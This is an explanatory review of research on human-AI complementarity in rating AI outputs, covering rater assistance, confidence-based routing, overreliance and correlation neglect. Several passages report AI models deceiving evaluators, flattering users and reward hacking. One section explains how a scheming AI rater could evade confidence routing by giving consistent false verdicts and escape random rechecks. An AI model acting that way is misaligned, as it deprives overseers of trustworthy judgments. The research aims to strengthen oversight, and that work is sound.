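# Human-AI complementarity in rating: when AI assistance helps or misleads human evaluators

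## Human raters, AI assistance and the terms used

Human-AI complementarity means that people and an AI system together judge more accurately than either would alone. It matters in AI safety because companies depend on people to judge whether an AI's answers are true, safe or honest, and that job gets harder as AI takes on more complex work. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) made it a stated goal at Google DeepMind in the blog post *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it on fact-checking in a paper of the same title.

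A rater is anyone a company or researcher pays or asks to judge an AI's output, for example whether it is accurate or better than another answer. Many raters are contract workers. Google does not publish how many work on its systems, but The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of as many as 12,000 across seven to ten contractors, and Futurism reported that one of these, GlobalLogic, paid $16 to $21 an hour. OpenAI has "AI trainers" who do similar work, according to Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, and the article's full headline adds that they "cheated with AI". If so, some raters get help from AI even where nobody has designed it for them. Researchers also hire raters by the hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. A chatbot user who clicks the thumbs-up button is also a rater, though an unpaid one.

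### Where ratings go

Ratings affect an AI most directly during training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint research with DeepMind, describes the basic method. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The system uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which behaviour the person would prefer, and the AI then practises to score well on those predictions. The backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that a person had to review around 0.1% of the AI's behaviour. Each choice, including a mistaken one, therefore influences a lot of behaviour that nobody reviews.

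Chatbots learn on the same principle, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model receives a prompt and writes several responses. The training system scores them on multiple reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

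Companies also use ratings for evaluation, to learn how good a model is before or after launch. Google told reporters that its "quality raters" do only evaluation, and that their feedback measures how well its systems work but does not directly change its models. The last use is monitoring what a model does once it is at work. This may involve judging a conversation or a long record of the steps an AI agent took on a task. *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* (Sampura Research, 2026) uses "judge" for any human, AI or hybrid system that makes such assessments. Sampura is a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers started.

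A wrong rating matters because training rewards the model whether or not the rating is correct. In the 2017 work, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced this behavior. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the same failure in text. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

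The damage can reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small test had liked it.

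The 2017 researchers had a simple fix for the deceptive robot hand. They drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and left the learning method unchanged.

### One sentence through a fact-check

Such a simple fix rarely works for text, so raters need another kind of help. Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's name for using AI to strengthen human supervision of AI. Most others call it "scalable oversight", a term Jain and colleagues avoid because it can also mean supervising a very large number of outputs. In rater assistance, one form of amplified oversight, the rater sees AI-produced material before deciding, such as a fact-check, a critique of the answer, or a pair of arguments for opposite conclusions.

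Bridgers (2024) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that the Google DeepMind team began with fact-checking because false statements by AI are already a safety problem, people find them hard to check, and judging whether a statement is true is less subjective than judging whether an answer is good.

In an example that Jain and colleagues present as typical of their test material, a user asks Google's chatbot why some lakes are green. The answer attributes the color to algae that thrive on phosphorus and nitrogen, then adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater judges only that sentence but also gets the full answer, because the sentence does not name the elements. The rater then searches the web and rates the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. A sentence is accurate only if every factual claim in it is accurate. For scoring, Jain and colleagues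 count "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, and they give no credit to a rater who declines to assess the sentence.

The researchers score a rater by comparing the rater's answers with golden labels, the answers they treat as correct. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their most common answer became its golden label. For the algae sentence, the label is "accurate". Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate, but the labels are still human judgments, so an ordinary rater who notices something that all three specialists missed will be scored as wrong.

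A majority vote takes the most common answer, and it works for ordinary raters too. If five people rate the algae sentence and three choose "accurate", the majority vote is correct although two individuals are wrong. Researchers can therefore report two accuracy figures for the same group, one for the average individual and one for the majority vote, and the second is usually higher.

Now the assistant. Jain and colleagues built an AI model with a search tool, and they print its complete output for a different sentence, about strawberries and vitamin C. The model first splits the sentence into claims:

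1. Strawberries are a source of vitamin C.
2. They contain enough of it to cover a large share of the recommended daily value.

Then the model searches the web, with one query about strawberries and another about the daily value. Each query returns around five results with a short snippet of each page. The model selects three quotations from the snippets, which must match the source word for word. The first, from a scientific article on berries, gives the vitamin C in fresh strawberries as generally 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams. The second gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg. The third, from a US government food database, gives 58.8 mg per 100 grams of raw strawberries. The model reasons that adults need 40 mg and 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source. It marks both claims accurate and, since every claim has to hold, marks the whole sentence accurate. It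 ends with the figure "high (95%)".

To calculate that figure, the researchers run the model 50 times on the same sentence, discard outputs with formatting faults (about 33 remain on average) and take a majority vote of the remaining verdicts. Confidence is the share of those verdicts that agree with the majority, regardless of the model's tone, so 95% means that about nineteen in twenty were "accurate". With two possible verdicts, it cannot fall below 50%. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of answers given 80% confidence should be correct. The rater sees only one of the runs, so the number describes the verdict better than the particular argument printed above it.

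An assistant can thus show a rater four separable things. The evidence is the quotations with links to their sources, without the assistant's reasoning or conclusion. The explanation is the assistant's account of how the quotations bear on each claim, which Jain and colleagues call reasoning. The verdict is the conclusion, here "accurate", which they call judgment, and the confidence is the percentage.

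The strawberry sample shows how much the choice can matter. Its explanation of the second claim uses the 58.8 mg figure and leaves out the range of 5 to 50 mg, although the first quotation on the list gives that range. At the bottom of the range, 100 grams of strawberries would cover an eighth of an adult's daily need instead of all of it. The sentence may well still be accurate, but only a rater who reads the quotations can notice the discrepancy and weigh it. Showing evidence also has a weakness, because the AI picked the quotations. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that a quotation could be genuine and still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

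### Combining people and AI

An AI that reaches verdicts can also work without a person, in which case it is called an AI rater. Hybridization combines the separate judgments of AI raters and human raters, usually by sending each item to one or the other. The simplest rule keeps the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and sends low-confidence items to a person. Under this rule, the AI's verdict on the strawberry sentence stands, at 95% confidence, while a sentence on which its runs split 55 to 45 goes to a person. A company can also show people the AI assistant's material on the low-confidence items, but the assistant's verdicts are least dependable on those items.

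The term "complementarity" comes from research on human-computer interaction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) set the standard that a team should be more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. "Appropriate reliance" comes from the study of automation. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in automation* that trust should match what a system can do. They contrasted pilots who let an autopilot crash their Airbus A320 with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

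Suppose raters judge 100 sentences, and the assistant's verdict is right on 80 of them.

| Correct answers | Assistant right (80 sentences) | Assistant wrong (20 sentences) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Raters without the assistant | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Raters with the assistant | 72 | 8 | 80 |

If AI assistance raises the raters' score from 70 to 80 but the AI alone also scores 80, there is no complementarity, because the raters have added nothing. Bansal and colleagues found that earlier studies of AI explanations had mostly not shown complementarity either. People did better with the AI's help, but the AI would have done better still without them.

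The middle columns explain the result. On the 20 sentences where the assistant is wrong, the raters fall from 14 correct answers without it to 8 with it. This drop in accuracy on items the assistant gets wrong is called overreliance. On the 80 sentences where the assistant is right, the raters still answer 8 wrongly, which is called under-reliance. If the raters had kept their 14 correct answers in the hard column, the total would have been 86, and the team would have beaten the AI. Bridgers warned in 2024 that an overall gain can hide this kind of loss, so an experiment that reports only average accuracy leaves the main question open.

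Overreliance and under-reliance have different baselines. Measuring overreliance requires a comparison group that worked unaided, because a rater who gets a sentence wrong with the assistant might have got it wrong anyway. If the assistant had marked the algae sentence inaccurate and a rater had agreed, that one answer would not be enough to show overreliance. Jain and colleagues define under-reliance relative to a perfect score, so measuring it requires no unaided group, and nearly any experiment will find some.

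Both measures also sort sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct. But an assistant can find the right quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who reads those quotations and answers correctly has sensibly relied on the assistant, yet the experiment counts the sentence as one the assistant got wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by whether each intermediate step was correct would measure overreliance more accurately.

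## Google DeepMind's case for complementarity as a goal

When Bridgers spoke in July 2024, the Google DeepMind team was aiming for complementarity but had no results yet. It wanted methods that would keep working as both models and people improved. Bridgers described the experiments as a sandwich. Ordinary raters are weaker fact-checkers than the AI assistant, which is weaker than expert fact-checkers, and the researchers try to bring raters and assistant together up to the experts' level. Bridgers hoped the same methods would also help experts, since future oversight may depend on them. But the experts supply the golden labels, so the experiments have no higher standard for measuring whether experts improve.

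The name "amplified oversight" appeared a month later in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), which defined its aim as supervising any single situation almost as well as a person who completely understood why the AI produced its output. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) "Amplified" refers to the difficulty of a single output, whereas "scalable" can suggest a large number of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI looking for flaws could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

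This is a much more demanding standard than complementarity. If the AI alone scores 80, the raters alone score 70, and the two together score 86, the team has achieved complementarity, even if the raters have little idea why the AI wrote what it did. But researchers can measure complementarity now, on any task that has golden labels.

In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues named two ways to reach complementarity, rater assistance and hybridization. The July talk had mentioned hybridization only in the narrower sense of choosing between kinds of assistance according to the model's confidence. They also asked for help in working out which skills are unique to people or to AI, how to tell whose judgment is more reliable on a given item, and how an AI can improve someone's reasoning without that person trusting it too much or too little. They urged AI safety researchers to learn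 from psychology, education and human-computer interaction, fields that have long worked on such questions.

In a short subsection on complementarity in their April 2025 plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues write that any well-designed form of assistance should let the human-AI team outperform both of its members. They also warn that a persuasive explanation may lead a rater to defer to the assistant every time, which would remove the point of having a person there. They support the optimistic claim with several works, including a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Jain and colleagues later cite the same review for the lesson that human-AI teams frequently underperform. Both readings can be right only because the plan's claim is limited to well-designed assistance, and the DeepMind team did not publish its own comparison of designs until October 2025.

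Shah, Irpan and colleagues planned to put most of the effort into debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge, although they also wanted that research to emphasise complementarity. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that debate still takes up most of the team's work on amplified oversight, and they give the complementarity paper one paragraph.

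### Why keep people once AI raters are better

Jain and colleagues submitted the first version of that paper on 30 October 2025, and it later appeared at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In the discussion, they consider whether people, even with assistance, will still add something on any items if AI raters become better than people. The December 2024 post had covered the same question under the heading "The Elephant in the Room". Jain and colleagues expect that people will remain necessary because of the strengths they may keep, because of human values, and because AI raters may not deserve trust.

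One argument for complementarity is that people keep some strengths because AI abilities are uneven. A model can outperform people across a field and still fail unexpectedly on particular problems, and its low confidence may help identify them. Jain and colleagues add that a team of human and AI raters may be harder to fool. Models in training sometimes find outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking, and outputs that fool AI raters may not fool people.

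Much of this rests on "possible" and "might", and the authors are right to hedge. The AI fact-checker in their own experiments, a fine-tuned version of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, already beat ordinary raters overall. People were more accurate only on the sentences where it was unsure. A more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct. If it errs on two sentences in 100 instead of 20, people can help with only those two, and they have to find them among the other 98. Correcting them could still be worthwhile, since a rare error may also be a dangerous one. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that people and AI still make different mistakes, but that assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

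Better models also make any remaining human advantage harder to measure. Jain and colleagues expect that researchers will struggle to collect golden labels from experts as AI improves. Those labels will also contain the experts' mistakes, so a rater who makes the same mistake is scored as correct and an AI that avoids it is scored as wrong. This hardly matters when the AI is much worse than the experts, but when it is about as good as they are, some of the apparent human advantage may come from errors that people share.

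The argument from values holds even if AI is cleverer than people. Jain and colleagues write that people are "definitionally more accurate" on the slice of data defined by human preferences. Human values keep changing, so an AI facing a completely new situation would have to consult people to find out what they want. Shah, Irpan and colleagues likewise keep people involved to protect human values, while letting them delegate more as their trust in the AI grows.

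The December 2024 post already contained this argument, and a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected to it. The reader wrote that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection, and might even prefer the result of a non-human process. The reader added that AI will eventually predict human behaviour in new situations too, so a safety plan should not depend on AI's inability to do so.

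Bridgers replied for the authors that "accuracy" was perhaps a misleading word. People can be wrong about what their values imply, especially under time pressure. But a value is a human value only if humans hold it, and an action that no one would endorse even under the best conditions is not in line with human values. Bridgers also sketched how people might write a constitution, a list of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people would deliberate over a series of questions, the AI would turn their answers into a draft, and the people would criticise it. The AI could object when a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

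The reader agreed with little except that people are the source of information about human values. The reader thought people are too inconsistent for a plan of making them more accurate to work, so researchers should look for an account of human values that holds up despite that inconsistency. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is also a physical system, and an AI that can accurately predict the committee's answer does not need it to meet.

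That last point is strong, but it omits that a committee must sometimes meet so that someone can check whether the predictions are accurate. The argument from values therefore supports asking people regularly and carefully, but gives much less support to having a paid rater judge every item. Shah, Irpan and colleagues themselves warn that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better, and that a reward model can then learn this rule from them.

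Bridgers chose fact-checking because the truth of a statement is less subjective than its quality, but for the same reason the argument from values doesn't apply to most of the task. It can't settle, for example, whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It could still apply to sentences that give an opinion or recommendation, which the instructions tell raters to count as accurate if the view is reasonable and widely held. Jain and colleagues concede that there may already be no good way to get golden labels for moral questions. The case for involving people is therefore strongest where researchers are least able to score their judgments. Experiments on facts may still show something about how people use an assistant in general, but they cannot show that the findings carry over to values.

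### If the assistant itself is suspect

An AI rater could also be accurate on average but untrustworthy. Jain and colleagues worry that future models may learn to scheme, meaning to pursue their own aims while hiding them, and could then sabotage the rating process. People scheme too, but societies have long experience deciding whom to trust and protecting important decisions from those they don't. This argument would justify keeping human raters as a safeguard even if they slightly lowered average accuracy.

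However, the same suspicion applies to the AI that helps the human raters. Hybridization by confidence is the most exposed, because its routing rule catches honest uncertainty but not deliberate deception. The confidence figure measures how often the model's own runs agree. A model that intended to pass certain false statements could return the same wrong verdict on every run. Its confidence would then be 100%, and the rule would never send those statements to a person.

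Companies could recheck a random sample of the confident verdicts, but rare sabotage is hard to find that way. Suppose an AI judges 10,000 items and falsifies ten of the verdicts. If people recheck 5% at random, the chance that their sample includes any of the ten is about 40%. They would have to recheck 20% to raise that chance to about 90%. They would also have to recognise that the verdict was false.

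A dishonest assistant has less room to mislead raters if it gives them evidence without a verdict. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a program checks the quotations against the search results, so the assistant cannot invent a source. It can still run the wrong search or leave out a quotation. In the strawberry example, the list of evidence included the range of 5 to 50 mg, which the explanation left out; an assistant that wanted to mislead would have dropped it from the list too. Raters also saw the search queries and results and could search the web themselves, so a careful rater who did not assume the list was complete had some chance of noticing such an omission.

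Google DeepMind's safety researchers have been wary of explanations for this reason. Shah, Irpan and colleagues contrast a well-designed oversight protocol with having an AI explain its outputs, which might produce "convincing, but bad-faith explanations". Replying to a reader of the 2024 summary, Shah said that asking one AI what another is doing, and rewarding the answers people like, would probably produce persuasive but wrong explanations. Debate is meant to help by giving a second AI an incentive to expose the first. It works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one, an assumption the 2025 plan treats as unproven.

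If AI raters are not trusted, a person in the process therefore needs a source of information that the suspect model does not control, such as an independent search or a second AI rewarded for finding fault. This is awkward because people need assistance most on the tasks they cannot check themselves.

### The appeal to law and disempowerment

Jain and colleagues also call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act and for preventing human disempowerment. The idea of disempowerment comes from Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people gradually losing influence as AI replaces them in the work that keeps institutions running. If AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, Jain and colleagues write, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". They call that the default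 trajectory and present complementarity research as one of the few technical ways to change it. They hope it could also delay mass job losses.

The legal claim overstates what Article 14 requires. The article obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The article contains no requirement that overseer and system together be more accurate than the system alone. Oversight by someone who can and does stop the system may satisfy it, even if that person doesn't improve accuracy.

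The disempowerment argument gives a reason to hope for complementarity but no evidence that anyone can achieve it. It is also in tension with the argument from distrust, because if AI raters might scheme, there is good reason to keep people involved even when they don't improve the score.

### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and started Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google researcher. A Bloomberg story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), described the project as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. According to Bloomberg, a disagreement led to Jain's departure. Some of the team were discouraged because the hybrid had performed only modestly better than AI alone, but Jain thought they had only begun to explore the approach. He left the team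 and continued the work in his own time, partly with his own money.

Sampura's initial grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is $11 million, of which $7 million is for the first year and $4 million is pledged. For the first six months the founders plan to build better judges and a leaderboard that compares people, AI systems and hybrids. After that they want AI companies to use the judges in training, evaluation and monitoring, possibly after a trial with outside evaluators. Later they would help people write the specifications that judges apply, since a perfect judge with a faulty specification still rewards the wrong behaviour.

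The founders say most researchers in the field use AI models instead of human judges, partly because this makes experiments faster and cheaper, and partly because these researchers expect people to matter less over time. The founders partly share this expectation, but think people will have complementary strengths for many years. They told Bloomberg they were open to the possibility that AI will turn out to be the best judge of AI.

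One reader of Sampura's announcement saw a contradiction in its aims. The founders want to help safety more than they help AI become more capable, yet they also want their methods to work on datasets that test capabilities. A judge that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones provides a better reward signal for any training run, including one meant to increase capabilities. The reader allowed that advancing safety and capabilities at the same speed might still be good overall, but called that a subtler claim than Sampura's.

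The reader also asked about "hill-climbing", Sampura's word for improving its judges step by step against the leaderboard. The reader suggested that the metric, like a specification, could be wrong or incomplete, and a team that tunes judges to one set of labels may build the labels' flaws into the judges. Shi and colleagues kept two of their eight datasets out of the tuning, which protects against judges that have only learned the quirks of familiar tests. Holding out datasets does not help if a label is mistaken, or if reasonable people disagree about it, as the reader expected them to over cultural bias or a user's dependence on a companion chatbot.

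Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, made a different complaint to Bloomberg, that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. She pointed out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than certify it as safe in general. By that reasoning, a company would learn little from a judge's average over many tasks until it knew which of its own uses those tasks resembled.

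## Theory: when people and an AI together can beat either alone

Whether people can improve on an AI's judgments depends largely on whether they make mistakes on the same items. Shi and colleagues therefore start by counting who is right on which items. Suppose people and an AI judge the same 100 items without seeing each other's answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
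| People wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, here 10%. The risk is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right, here 20%. An oracle router is a hypothetical program that always picks the correct answer when either people or the AI have it. It fails only on the 10% of items that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. No one could build it, because it would need the right answers in advance, but its score is the highest possible for any method that chooses between the two.

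The oracle's score equals the AI's score plus the opportunity (80 + 10), and also the people's score plus the risk (70 + 20). Its gain over the better source is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 10 points. If either is zero, choosing between the answers cannot beat the better source. On real tasks the opportunity is well above zero. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and Shi and colleagues measured 12.7%.

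### Errors in common

The opportunity depends on how much the AI's and people's errors overlap, as well as on their overall scores. With the AI at 80 and people at 70, the oracle could score anything from 80, if people were right only where the AI was right too, to 100, if there were no items that both missed. If the errors were independent, people would miss 30% of the AI's 20 errors, so both would miss six items and the oracle would score 94. In the table, both miss 10 items, which is 4 more than under independence. Shi and colleagues call this difference the excess joint error. With the two scores held fixed, each extra shared error takes one item from the opportunity and one from the risk, so it lowers the oracle's score by one point.

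Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people and machines make the same errors. They distorted 1,200 photographs of everyday objects at four levels of noise and had 145 people and five image-recognition programs name the object. A statistical model combined the answers of two judges at a time and estimated the correlation between their underlying scores, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program. A program that is somewhat less accurate than a person can therefore be a better partner for that person than a second person would be.

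Their test for complementarity was stricter than the usual one, because the mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. It did so only in a fairly narrow band where person and program were about equally accurate. Lower correlation between the two would widen the band, but even at zero correlation the band would have limits. But when one judge is much weaker than the other, a statistical combination can do better with more correlation, because the weak judge's score helps cancel noise that the two share. A router can't do this because it only picks one of the answers.

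Confidence also affects how accurate the combination is. At the second-highest noise level, combining a person's and a program's answers alone gave 76.9% accuracy. Adding a confidence rating from each raised it to 84.1%.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people and an AI err on different items. They may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. In one of the paper's experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while people saw the AI's estimate and a photograph of the house. The photograph gave people information the AI lacked, and the team did better than either alone. A fact-checking rater has less of this advantage because the rater and the assistant search the same web, so more of the rater's contribution has to come from reading the pages better than the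 assistant does.

It is also hard to make a model's errors differ from people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models on forecasting benchmarks do not naturally have the error pattern that complementarity requires, and that prompts written to create such differences had limited effect.

### How assistance can lower the ceiling

Now suppose that people see the AI's verdict before they answer, and that the AI's own answers stay the same.

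| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| People wrong | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

People have improved from 70 to 76, but the oracle has fallen from 90 to 84, so a router could now add at most 4 points to the AI's accuracy instead of 10. The cause is overreliance, since people now correctly answer only 4 of the 20 items the AI gets wrong, down from 10. The assistance has made people's answers more like the AI's, which raises their average accuracy but makes them less useful as a check.

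How much this matters depends on how a company uses the ratings. If it uses the raters' answers directly, 76 is an improvement on 70. If it plans to combine them with the AI's answers, it was better off with the unaided raters.

The oracle limits only methods that choose between two separate answers. Assistance can also lead a person to an answer that neither the person nor the AI had alone, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also argues. Hemmer and colleagues split the possible gain into an inherent part, which comes from picking the more accurate member on each item, and a collaborative part, which arises only when the two work together. In the first table, the person and the AI both get 10 items wrong, so no router can recover them. A rater who reads a quotation that the assistant found but misunderstood might get some of them right.

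### Which items to send to a person

A real router has to decide without knowing who is right. On the items that it leaves with the AI, the hybrid scores the same as the AI. On the items that it sends to people, the hybrid gains every item that only people get right and loses every item that only the AI gets right. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, change nothing. Adding the items that both get right to each side gives a simple rule:

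*gain over the AI = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on those items)*

Suppose that a router sends people 20 of the 100 items in the first table. People and the AI are both right on 5 of them, only people on 8, only the AI on 4, and neither on 3. People get 13 right (65%) and the AI 9 (45%), so the gain is 20% × 20 points, or 4 points, and the hybrid scores 84. The router finds 8 of the 10 items in the opportunity but achieves less than half of the possible gain, because it also sends people 4 items that only the AI gets right. If it sent the other 80 items too, the score would fall by 14 points to 70, the score of people alone.

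The router should therefore send an item to people when they are more likely than the AI to get it right. Low AI confidence is not enough reason to send it, because people may be even less accurate on that item. For example, if the AI is right 55% of the time on a certain kind of sentence and people are right 50% of the time, the AI should rate those sentences.

The AI's confident errors are a harder problem. An AI that gave every item in the example 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the router couldn't use that confidence to choose which items to send to people. In Xu and colleagues' tests, routing by confidence sent people only 9 of the 85 items that people got right and the AI got wrong.

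Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains the router on people's actual decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to pass an item to the expert. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn which kinds of items the expert is good at, even where the classifier is fairly confident.

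The method assumes that the expert will keep answering as they did in those samples. Shi and colleagues object that standard learning to defer treats the person as a "static oracle" whose skill does not change with assistance or practice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, add that in these methods the AI hands over the decision without sharing any of its information.

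That is a reasonable assumption if the person works unaided, but it fails if a company trains the router on unaided answers and then shows raters the assistant's verdict. In the example of the 20 items, if the verdict leads raters to switch to the wrong answer on 5 of the 8 that only they had right, and to correct 3 of the 4 that only the AI had right, the gain falls from 4 points to 2. The company would have to retrain the router on new answers from raters who have seen the verdict.

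### When the rater has the last word

In rater assistance there may be no router, and the rater makes the final decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, do similar accounting for this case. If the rater never abandons an answer on which rater and AI already agree, the final score can differ from the AI's only where the rater overrides it. Each correct override adds one correct item and each mistaken override removes one, so the assisted rater beats the AI exactly when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Under the same assumption, assistance raises the rater's score exactly when correct switches to the AI's answer outnumber mistaken ones.

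Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then gave a final one. In three, the clinicians and AI together beat either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and mistaken overrides outnumbered correct ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's habit of correcting it.

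Their counts point to under-reliance instead. The clinicians corrected the AI's errors reliably enough, but they lost because they often ignored its good advice. In the study of knee scans, radiologists who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 202 times out of 223, and those who had been wrong when the AI was right kept theirs 238 times out of 284. In the other three failures, clinicians kept a right answer about 85% of the time and a wrong one about 60% to 65% of the time.

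### Double counting and trust

A person who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse by seeing an informative answer. Amin and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of assistance as the new information the AI supplies minus a penalty for combining it badly, so assistance does harm when the penalty is larger. In November 2026, the same six researchers developed the idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which works out how large the penalty is and where it matters.

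Their model treats the evidence on a yes-or-no question as a pool of cues, of which the person holds some and the AI holds some. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds. Two numbers describe the person's behaviour. The first, correlation awareness, runs from 0 for someone who treats everything from the AI as new to 1 for someone who allows fully for the overlap. The second is trust, the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is the ideal weight for someone who has judged the overlap correctly. Someone with no awareness adds up the evidence like this, and answers yes if the total is positive:

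*total = own log-odds + trust × the AI's log-odds*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose a rater has read an article that makes "accurate" four times as likely as "inaccurate", and has also noticed a detail that favours "inaccurate" by six to one. The combined odds are 4 to 6, so the rater leans towards "inaccurate". The assistant has found only the article, and reports "accurate" with 80% confidence, which is odds of 4 to 1. This verdict gives the rater no new evidence, but a rater who treats it as independent confirmation multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 6, and switches to "accurate" with 73% confidence. Researchers call this kind of double counting "correlation neglect".

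Kong and colleagues find three possible outcomes, depending on the overlap and on how good the AI is. The team is most accurate in the region of complementarity, the unaided person in the region of impairment, and the AI alone in the region of automation. The table applies their formulas to a person who is right 70% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap. Its entries are the AI's accuracy when it works alone.

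| Overlap | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | up to 90% | 90% to 95% |
| 50% | never | up to 75% | 75% to 77% |
| 90% | below 68% | 68% to 70.7% | 70.7% to 71% |

The last column stops where it does because an AI whose evidence mostly repeats the person's cannot be much more accurate than the person. As the overlap grows, the range of AI accuracy in which the team beats both the person and the AI narrows from both ends. For any overlap above zero, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with this person, who adds noise to its answers. A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never make the team less accurate than the AI alone.

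Under the paper's main theorem, which covers complete neglect, the team can do worse than the stronger of the person and the AI, but never worse than both. An MIT press release, published by WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, goes too far when it says that with high overlap and strong neglect the team will do worse than either would alone.

Trusting the AI less can help or hurt. A rater who gave the assistant's verdict a quarter of its full weight would multiply the odds in the example by about 1.4 instead of 4, and would correctly stay with "inaccurate". Lower trust protects raters from a weak AI that repeats what they already know, but it also makes them underuse the evidence from a strong one, so automation becomes the best choice sooner as the AI improves.

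### What the ChatBench data show

To estimate these quantities, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

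Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, even though the estimated trust was only 0.285, meaning workers gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. Accuracy could still rise this much because an AI that is nearly always right on a question provides very strong evidence. If the AI has a 98% chance of being right, its odds of 49 to 1 shrink to about 3 to 1 at that weight, which still outweighs the judgment of a worker who is 70% sure of a different answer.

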